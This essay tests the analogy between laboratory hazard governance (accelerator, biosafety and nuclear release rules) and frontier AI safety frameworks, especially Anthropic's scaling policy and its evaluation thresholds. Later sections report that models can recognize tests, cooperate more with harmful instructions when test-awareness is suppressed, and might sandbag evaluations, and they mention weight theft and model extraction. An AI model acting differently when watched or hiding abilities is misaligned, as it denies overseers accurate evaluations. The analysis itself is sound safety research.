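# Laboratory Safety Governance and Frontier AI: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

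## What is laboratory hazard governance, and how can its fit with AI be tested?

Laboratory hazard governance is the set of rules, roles and reviews a research institution uses to keep dangerous experiments from harming people. It applies to work with radiation, toxic gas, high voltage and live pathogens, and the routine is similar for all of them. Someone describes the work and lists what could go wrong. That list determines the precautions, and permission depends on those precautions. The people doing the work then stay within the agreed limits and stop or report when something goes wrong.

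Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have borrowed parts of this routine. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, loosely follow biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for work with dangerous microbes. Whether this borrowing makes sense depends on why the practices work in laboratories, which is easiest to see by following a dangerous experiment through a lab.

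### A particle accelerator at a national laboratory

At BELLA, a centre within Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, physicists accelerate electrons by firing very short laser pulses into a plasma (a gas of charged particles). The largest laser there delivers 40 joules in about 40 millionths of a billionth of a second. Physicists use plasma because it can accelerate particles over a much shorter distance than a conventional accelerator needs. The main danger is radiation, though the laser can also injure eyes.

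For this kind of experiment, safety review began at the concept stage. Wim Leemans, who then headed the division, told Berkeley Lab that his group took the concept to the radiation safety committee and asked for help finding a way to do it safely. The radiation staff were there the night the laser first produced electrons.

Berkeley Lab's formal procedure requires one authorization for the work and another for each worker (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The person leading an activity enters its tasks and hazards in an online system. The laboratory's safety division has already given each hazard one of three risk levels, and the whole activity takes the level of its worst hazard. Line managers can approve low- and moderate-risk work themselves, but the safety division must also agree to high-risk work. Managers then decide whether each worker may do the job alone, only under direct supervision, or not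 at all.

While running, BELLA must stay inside a "safety envelope", a list of limits on its operation. One limit, described in *Accelerator safety @ LBL BELLA Laser Wakefield Accelerators* (Nakamura, Kisyov and van Tilborg, 2024), caps electron energy at 10 billion electronvolts, give or take 5%. By 2024 the machine was ready to go higher, but the physicists first had to get the envelope changed. They had begun talks with the radiation staff and the Department of Energy's local office in 2023. A formal review, with a new analysis of the radiation hazard, started in April 2024, and a technical review followed in August. In October the radiation safety committee was due to consider the proposal to replace the cap on electron energy with a limit set by the laser's power. The three physicists reported that changing an envelope can take a year and that safety requirements can be the main driver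 of a new project's cost and schedule. Their frank account of the delay is more credible because they gave it at a Department of Energy safety workshop.

Berkeley Lab (2025) gives employees, affiliates and subcontractors the same authority to stop work if something looks wrong, whatever their rank or experience. Whoever stops work alerts the people nearby, helps make the area safe, and tells line management and the site operations centre. Work can restart only after managers have assessed the hazard, corrected it, checked the correction and briefed everyone affected, and the safety division has agreed.

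The system fails to protect people when the work no longer matches the description that somebody approved. Battelle's *The Safe Conduct of Research*, a 2019 booklet for the nonprofit contractor's affiliated laboratories, gives a 2013 accident as a case study. Researchers had run a vessel of molten salt open for two years without their managers noticing. It then sat idle for two years for lack of money and was restarted under paperwork that did not cover the open arrangement. While a researcher and a guest were testing it, built-up pressure threw steam and salt out of the top, injuring the researcher's arm, shoulder, chest and head.

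### Who owns and oversees a national laboratory

The federal government owns Berkeley Lab, and the University of California runs it under contract. The Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* describes the general arrangement, in which the government sets research objectives and controls safety, security and spending, while a private organization handles daily operations. That organization can be a university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The department sponsors 16 of the country's 41 contractor-run federal research centres, according to Gallo's (2026) report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Contracts run for up to five years, but renewals make the relationships long. One laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

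That contract binds the contractor to safety rules. Under the Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), all work follows a cycle of defining the task, analysing its hazards, developing controls, working within them, and learning from the result. The department's own managers remain ultimately responsible.

Parts of this structure are changing. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August 2026, including 34 in the laboratory's contract. Berkeley Lab says the commitment to integrated safety management has not weakened, and Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* still lists the order on that subject, alongside changes dated August 18. A separate proposal, described in the industrial hygiene association AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health,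 Safety Regulations* (2026), would remove several sections of the rules protecting contractors' workers. Berkeley Lab is still updating its own procedures to reflect the directive changes, so some of the details above may change.

### A virus experiment at a university

Boston University, a private institution, runs the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, where some staff work in protective suits at biosafety level 4, the highest level. The university's biosafety committee reviews experiments there. Its members are scientists and local residents, according to Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain*, a rebuttal of press reports about one study. Both the committee and the city's Public Health Commission had approved that study.

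Boston University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) May 20, 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the committee considered four protocols in an hour, all at biosafety level 4. In one, Robert Davey proposed to continue testing treatments for filoviruses (Ebola's family), hantaviruses and other lethal viruses in rodents, ferrets and possibly monkeys. The reviewers were satisfied with his disinfection method, either 10% bleach for 30 minutes or a commercial product for 10 minutes. Inspectors had visited his laboratory three times that year and had no concerns.

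The committee then asked for corrections. It was unclear whether the level-4 procedures covered ferrets. Andes virus appeared in the description of the work but not in the list of hazardous agents, so Davey had to add it to the list or remove it from the description. He also had to name the genetically altered viruses he planned to use. Davey, who sits on the committee, did not vote. Twelve members voted for conditional approval and two abstained.

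Precautions sometimes depend on the staff as well as the microbe. At the same meeting, the committee conditionally approved work with a strain of mpox virus at level 4 rather than the usual level 3, because the staff who would do it had trained at level 4. An obvious weakness of this system is that colleagues review each other's work (Davey was lead reviewer for two of the other three protocols). But it takes a colleague's expertise to notice that one hantavirus is missing from a list.

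Eleven days later, a glove tore on a suit in a level-4 laboratory. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) shows that the university judged that nobody had been exposed, informed the Boston Public Health Commission and retrained the employee. Follow-up can take much longer. UMass Chan Medical School's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a needlestick from the previous July among the cases still open in January. It happened in a level-3 laboratory and involved possible exposure to tuberculosis.

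Ownership and control are therefore arranged differently here than at Berkeley. The university runs the building, employs the investigators and convenes the committee. The city commission and the federal government are outside the university, and the federal National Institutes of Health attaches biosafety rules to its research funding.

### What frontier AI developers do

An AI developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, which are stored as a very large file of numbers, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer tests the model, partly through capability evaluations, which measure what it can do and in particular whether it can do anything dangerous. Often the company's own staff use the model before release, to write code or help with research, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the developer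 releases the model, usually as an online service. If the model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

These companies are, to a large extent, research institutions. They employ scientists, publish papers and run experiments whose results nobody can predict, and people in the field call them labs. They also compete with one another to sell what they make, and no government department owns their buildings or sets their research objectives. The national laboratories differ sharply on competition. Gallo notes that a federally funded centre may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

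### How to test the comparison

Listing similarities and differences does little by itself to show whether an analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' attempts to work out what does. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described an analogy as a table with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the cases. Vertical relations connect features within a case, such as a cause and its effect. Hesse thought a sound argument from analogy needed horizontal similarities that are observable, vertical relations that are causal, and no known essential difference between the cases.

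The word "essential" is difficult to apply because which differences matter depends on the conclusion. Some arguments from rectangles to boxes are very good, even though a box's third dimension looks about as essential as a difference can be.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account starts with the vertical relations. Bartha first requires prior association, a clear connection within the familiar case between the features that both cases share and the further feature one hopes to infer. He also requires potential for generalization, which means there is reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it.

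Geometry offers a simple example of how to test an analogy. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? The proof for rectangles helps answer this, while counting resemblances between the shapes does not. If a rectangle has sides *x* and *y*, the perimeter fixes *x* + *y*, and the area *xy* is largest when the sides are equal, because the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, these can be the face areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. Their sum is half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the face areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The result extends to three dimensions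 because the proof doesn't depend on there being only two.

A safety practice can be tested the same way, by finding the condition that makes it work in the laboratory and checking whether that condition holds for AI. BELLA's energy cap protects people because physicists can calculate beforehand how much radiation a beam will produce and how much shielding it needs. A cap on an AI model's abilities would need a comparable way to predict harm from measured abilities. Without one, the cap might still do some good, but BELLA's cap would not be evidence that it does. Passing the test does not prove that a practice will work for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many arguments by analogy aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation.

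Five conditions seem to carry most of the weight in laboratories.

- The hazard is gradable beforehand, so that reviewers can match precautions to it before work starts.
- It stays in place, behind walls and procedures that keep it within a defined space.
- Those who do the work share the harm, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.
- The work is affordable to stop, in the sense that a halt costs time and money but does not ruin whoever calls it.
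- The work is stoppable from outside, by someone with the power to compel a halt against the wishes of the people running it.

BELLA meets the five conditions fairly well. Its radiation ends when the laser stops, apart from any material the beam has made radioactive, and the physicists and technicians are closest to it. BELLA is weakest on affordability, since a year's delay uses up much of a grant that lasts only a few years. Laboratory practices differ in which conditions they need. A rule that anyone may stop work depends heavily on stops being affordable, but checking a worker's training before the job starts hardly does. Much of laboratory practice could therefore still apply to AI even if AI failed one condition.

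### The dispute over biological risk

Some people reject the comparison with biology more or less completely. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens have a narrow attack surface (the range of places where a threat can do damage) because they attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts, markets and politics, few of which are understood to be robust. Biology also has more developed mitigations, including decades of work on laboratory accidents and an international ban on biological weapons, whereas Manheim considered the remedies for AI almost entirely theoretical. He also found no equivalent in AI to biology's safety standards. Biologists have mandatory reporting and known bodies to report to, and they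 generally accept safety protocols because the protocols protect them personally.

In a comment on Manheim's post, a reader who signs as Steve objected to weighing analogies against disanalogies. Steve argued that a disanalogy can defeat a particular point someone draws from a comparison, but that it makes no sense to call a disanalogy compelling in general. Suppose someone argues that the world may neglect its defences against AI even after a frightening incident, because it neglected its defences against pandemics even after COVID. Pointing out that pathogens have a narrower attack surface does not answer this argument, which is about how societies respond to warnings.

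Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners could separate these things, but said that in practice people were not doing so. He still strongly opposed sweeping claims such as "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". Their views were closer than they sound in the exchange, since Manheim had already written that disanalogies alone are no reason to reject parallel approaches. Steve is right about method, and his point is close to Bartha's. The difference in attack surface is a good reason to doubt that society can prepare for AI as it prepares for influenza, but it has no bearing on whether a developer should need a second signature before starting a risky experiment.

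Some of the gaps that Manheim listed have since closed, at least partly. He wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents and that nobody had to follow safety standards, but neither is true of Europe now. The European Union's AI Act, whose impact Manheim called unclear, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Manheim's claim that there were no standards for developing risky new systems also needs qualifying, because developers have written their own, such as Anthropic's safety levels. He is still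 right that no international law bans the development of dangerous AI. Legislators can fill such gaps, but they cannot make a model's dangers measurable in advance.

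## Can the danger be graded before the work begins?

Biologists can usually judge the danger of an experiment in advance because people have already caught the disease. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had compiled records of 3,921 infections among people who worked in or around laboratories. Fewer than one in five followed a known accident, and breathing in contaminated droplets was a plausible cause of most of the rest. The four biosafety levels are based on records like these and on doctors' experience of treating patients.

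### How a microbe gets its level

American laboratories take their biosafety levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. The assessment starts with how the agent infects people, how small a dose is enough to infect them, how ill they become, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. No single factor determines the level. The best-known species of Ebola virus is still a level-4 agent, even though doctors now have a vaccine and antibody treatments for it.

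Assessors then consider the procedure, because the same microbe can need different precautions for different tasks. A technician can prepare a tuberculosis patient's sputum for the microscope at level 2 if the method does not release droplets into the air. Growing the bacteria in culture produces far more of them and requires level 3.

Each level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds more.

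| Level | Typical agents | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice at an open bench, such as washing hands and keeping food out |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Staff with training in pathogens, limits on entry, and a ventilated cabinet for any step that could splash or spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet for all open work with the agent, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
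| 4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | An isolated zone, sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, and a shower on the way out |

The precautions follow from the reason for the grade. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so level 3 laboratories control their air. A scale that ranked microbes only by severity would give laboratory designers little help. This is also why Boston University's biosafety committee paid close attention to a virus that was missing from a list. Reviewers have done most of the grading once they know the agent and the procedure.

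### From microbes to models

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

Under the policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. ASL-1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

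Anthropic kept some of the logic of biosafety. A model's level could come down if society's defences improved, much as a microbe becomes less alarming once a treatment exists. But a virologist can look up the level of a known virus before the virus arrives, whereas a developer has to train and test a new model to find out which safeguards it needs.

Anthropic tried to get around this with a safety buffer. Its 2023 policy required tests whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. This buffer was the closest the policy came to grading a hazard in advance, and it lasted about a year. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the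 company replaced it with informal estimates in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted then that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

As early as 2023, one critic pointed out that the people who drew up the biosafety levels could fill each tier with named pathogens, whereas the AI tiers had to be speculative. The critic still thought the policy was much better than none. Another reader, who had worked in level-3 laboratories, thought biosafety was a good metaphor and worried more that the commitments were voluntary.

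Later versions of Anthropic's policy moved further from the biosafety levels used in biology. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to a set of safeguards; before that, it had also described models. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

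That seems right, and it may matter more than the missing list of names. A microbe's traits occur together, so anyone who knows that a sample is Marburg virus also knows roughly how it spreads and how often it kills. A model's abilities are much less closely linked. When Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4.6 saved at different points in training, some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, which shows how loosely one ability predicts another. Anthropic cautiously counted the best score that any version had achieved.

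### Why Anthropic gave up the tiers

The tiers did some good at first. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. ASL-3 addressed a fairly definite threat, namely people with modest resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Engineers therefore knew what they had to guard against, as the designers of a tuberculosis laboratory do.

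Deciding when a model had reached a tier was harder. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be reasonably clear but found them "far more ambiguous" in practice. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

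Anthropic also suspected that, acting alone, it could not meet the requirements of the upper tiers, ASL-4 and ASL-5, partly because the think tank RAND judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the requirements easy to meet, but said that this would have defeated their purpose.

Expensive tiers with vague boundaries also create a bad incentive. According to Williams and Freund, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a halt, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. That could have misled the public about the risk. Biologists face a similar temptation, since work at level 4 is slow and expensive, but they don't write the manual and can't save money by arguing that Ebola is less dangerous than it is. An AI developer sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets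 the result, so it can easily read an ambiguous result as falling below the threshold.

This is an argument about incentives, and Williams and Freund do not document a case in which Anthropic hid a threshold crossing. Its record at ASL-3 suggests the opposite, because it applied those safeguards when it was unsure whether it needed them. But Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and the incentive to hide a crossing would be much stronger at a level it could barely afford.

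Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with escalating tiers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed them and dropped an implied promise to pause. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its existing safeguards. For more capable models, it now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

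Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not restore the advantage of a biosafety level, which is that two laboratories using the same procedure on the same microbe will start from the same precautions.

### The thresholds now in force

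The current policy is version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. It still has thresholds, but Anthropic has had trouble deciding what they mean. The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest example.

In March 2025 this threshold had two parts. The lower, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily have the same effect. In April Anthropic said it meant doubling progress.

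In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means something like an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that comes from multiplying 9 by 2.

The July revision also specified that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Currently, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To apply the second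 test, someone has to measure progress, estimate what it would have been without AI, and forecast what comes next. Microbiologists seldom have to make judgments like these before they start work.

Four judgements about this threshold appeared within six days in November 2026. On November 5, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The next day, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been passed, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted version.

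According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said on November 9 that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, the company declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

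Better access to the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations who had seen it were still very unsure how to combine it.

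The timing fits the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed after it had removed the most burdensome consequences of doing so. Crossing it now mainly commits the company to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and to safety goals it had already published. But METR's findings had come out five days earlier, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the incentives or the findings mattered more.

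Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0 it covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers such as an expert team with moderate resources. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August risk report, its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The change also tightened the threshold in one respect, because it now includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while version 3.0 counted only those that could do far more.

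### Why tests of a model give weak grades

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how a developer can run out of clear evidence. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It could rule this out for earlier models with benchmark tasks, since a model that failed short tasks could hardly do a researcher's whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of these tasks. Anthropic said on February 10 that the model was still below the threshold, but that ruling out AI R&D-4 with confidence was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

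Much of that judgement came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher, even with the tooling improvements expected soon. A few months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) listed several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available on the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result was compatible with a risk of 40%. Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never directly said that the model fell short. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, wording that METR thought could nudge employees towards understating what the model could do.

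METR had another reason to distrust surveys. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied largely on its own tests and the months of public use after the release. Public use provides good evidence, but too late for grading a model before release.

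Part of the problem is that a test shows what a model did, which may be less than it can do. Researchers call this under-elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) as with Anthropic's standard one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's account, reports that the model produced a 427-fold speed-up with the experimental scaffold, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work.

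Some surveyed employees thought that a powerful enough scaffold would already bring Opus 4.6 up to the threshold. If they were right, the grade applies to the model and its scaffold together, and users can keep improving scaffolds long after the developer finishes testing. The closest parallel in biology is that a microbe's biosafety level depends partly on the procedure. But a biosafety committee approves the procedure along with the microbe, while no developer can list every scaffold its customers will write.

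Models can also recognize when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it does will receive too favourable a grade. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested and repeating its automated behaviour audits. Some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while most other results hardly changed. The model may be somewhat easier to misuse in the real world than in the tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do so with real users too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's discussion of both explanations and says it should not be very hard to find out which is true.

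That experiment measured behaviour and doesn't show that Opus 4.6 concealed any abilities. But a model that recognizes tests could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibilities that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes and have stronger hidden abilities. Experiments on microbes can give misleading results for many reasons, but a ferret's infection does not change because researchers are assessing it.

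Tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each problem, and Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. The Next Web reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research had also stopped registering gains. Outside the company, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. Developers can write harder tests, but a useful test of work that takes an expert several weeks is expensive to build and slow to check.

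Time pressure adds to these problems. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company saw no sign that the model had dangerous goals and thought the risk small, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they do not fully understand. As models become more useful, it will be harder to avoid using them in their own evaluations.

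Even if someone solved these problems and measured a model's abilities perfectly, we would still not know how much harm it could cause. Biologists grade a virus largely by what it has done to people, whereas Anthropic has to guess what an attacker would do with a model. It says it has a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. Its measurements also sometimes conflict. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a suite of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to users in a trial with experts.

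### Laboratories work with unknowns too

A defender of the comparison can reply that biologists do not always know what they are handling. In early 2020 nobody knew how dangerous the new coronavirus was. The CDC advised laboratories to grow it only at level 3 but allowed routine testing of patients' samples at level 2. The biosafety manual has a standing rule for a similar situation, which requires laboratories to handle a close relative of a level-4 virus at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the grade.

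Biologists have graded the danger of a whole technology. In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew what the results might do. Two years later the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that sorted the experiments into four levels of physical containment and forbade a few outright. As evidence of safety accumulated, the agency relaxed the rules. The first grades were largely guesses, but they let work continue while scientists learned more.

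Danger is hardest to grade in research that may make a pathogen more dangerous, because the experiment creates the thing that needs a grade. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 bird flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between cages. The group could not have known beforehand that it would succeed, so it worked in a level-3 laboratory with extra precautions. Similarly, researchers in the Boston University study that drew the hostile press reports gave the original strain of the COVID virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. In mice highly susceptible to the virus, the original strain killed every animal, Omicron killed none, and the hybrid killed 80%. The team had worked at level 3, the level for the original strain, and the hybrid turned out to be no deadlier than that strain.

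AI developers can copy much of this, and in places they already do. The obvious provisional grade for a new model is its predecessor's. Anthropic claims in its August risk report that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also acted on a provisional grade when it applied ASL-3 before it was sure that it needed to. For Opus 4.6, it prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that AI R&D-4 would have required, so that its compliance would not depend on its uncertain view that the model was below the threshold. This is much like treating a virus of uncertain danger as level 4 until the data come in, and it is a sensible response to weak tests.

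However, an AI model's parent is a less reliable guide to its danger. The Boston hybrid fell between its two parents, but developers build each model to outdo the last. The same August report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The steps between models may also be getting larger. Zinner explains that the threshold Anthropic declared met in November concerns a doubling in the pace at which AI improves.

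It is also harder to place an AI model in a higher safety tier when its danger is uncertain. A virologist who is unsure about a new virus can take it to a level-4 laboratory, where the suits and filters work even on viruses that nobody has studied. A developer that is unsure about a new model has no comparable option. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, and nobody yet knows how to provide some of the protection that the highest tiers would have needed. A developer can still limit the model's permissions or number of users, but choosing those limits requires some idea of what the model might do.

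Research that enhances pathogens is also an uncomfortable precedent, because biologists and governments have never agreed that provisional grades are enough. After the ferret experiments, flu researchers paused such work for about a year. The US government stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017, then introduced a special review for proposals that could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous work of this kind until there was a new policy. Anyone who cites this research as evidence that institutions can manage unknown hazards should also mention these pauses.

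AI most lacks this part of biology's practice of moving in small steps, with time to assess the results after each. The sixfold buffer of 2023 was an attempt at this, but it failed because nobody could say how much warning it gave. A replacement would need measurements that change before a dangerous ability appears. METR has suggested that Anthropic track trends in the efficiency of its algorithms and in its spending on AI research. Those trends could give warning that the next model will be a large step up, but little indication of which dangerous abilities it will have.

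## Can an AI hazard be contained in one place?

A level-4 laboratory can hold even a virus that nobody has graded. Nuclear engineers can be more precise, calculating how much of a known material would get past the barriers in a given accident. Their formula splits containment into parts that are easy to compare with AI.

### How nuclear engineers calculate a release

Facilities that handle plutonium or uranium have to plan for fires, spills and explosions. For each accident, safety analysts estimate the source term, which is the amount of radioactive material that would reach the outside air in a form people can inhale. They multiply five factors:

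source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

The meanings below follow those in a standard from the Department of Energy, or DOE. The values are only an illustration.

| Factor | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | How much material the accident could act on | 1,000 g |
| Damage ratio | The share of it that the accident actually affects | 0.1 |
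| Airborne release fraction | The share of the affected material that gets into the air | 0.001 |
| Respirable fraction | The share of the airborne material fine enough to inhale | 0.1 |
| Leak path factor | The share of that which gets through filters, doors and walls | 0.1 |

Suppose a fire in a room that holds a kilogram of radioactive powder reaches 100 grams of it. A thousandth of that, 0.1 grams, rises into the air, and a tenth of the airborne powder, 0.01 grams, is fine enough to inhale. The filters stop nine-tenths of the fine powder, so 0.001 grams, or one milligram, gets out.

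Real values come from experiments that began in the 1960s, in which researchers dropped powders, boiled liquids and burned contaminated waste to see how much material became airborne. DOE's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994) compiles the results for analysts.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the release. With 500 grams in the room, the same fire would release 0.0005 grams. A facility can therefore limit its worst accident by keeping less material in one place. Analysts also calculate the release from each accident with and without the protective systems. In the example, 0.01 grams would escape without the filters, so the filters cut the release tenfold.

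Distance protects people too, because a cloud thins as it spreads. DOE's analysts calculate the dose to a worker 100 metres from the release using χ/Q, the concentration of material in the air at that spot divided by the rate of release. DOE re-examined its standard value for χ/Q in *Technical Report for Calculations of Atmospheric Dispersion at Onsite Locations* (2020). If the concentration at the site fence is a tenth of that at 100 metres, someone at the fence inhales a tenth as much material in the same time.

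### Putting model weights into the formula

Each copy of a model carries the whole hazard, so a developer that deletes half its copies has not halved the danger. Deleting extra, less secure copies still makes theft less likely, though it doesn't reduce what a successful thief gets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) lists such copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker can get in.

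The damage ratio is usually close to zero or one, because half of a weights file is nearly useless and a complete file gives its holder the whole model. The main exception is model extraction, also in RAND's catalogue, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to build an imitation. An imitation weaker than the original is something like a partial release.

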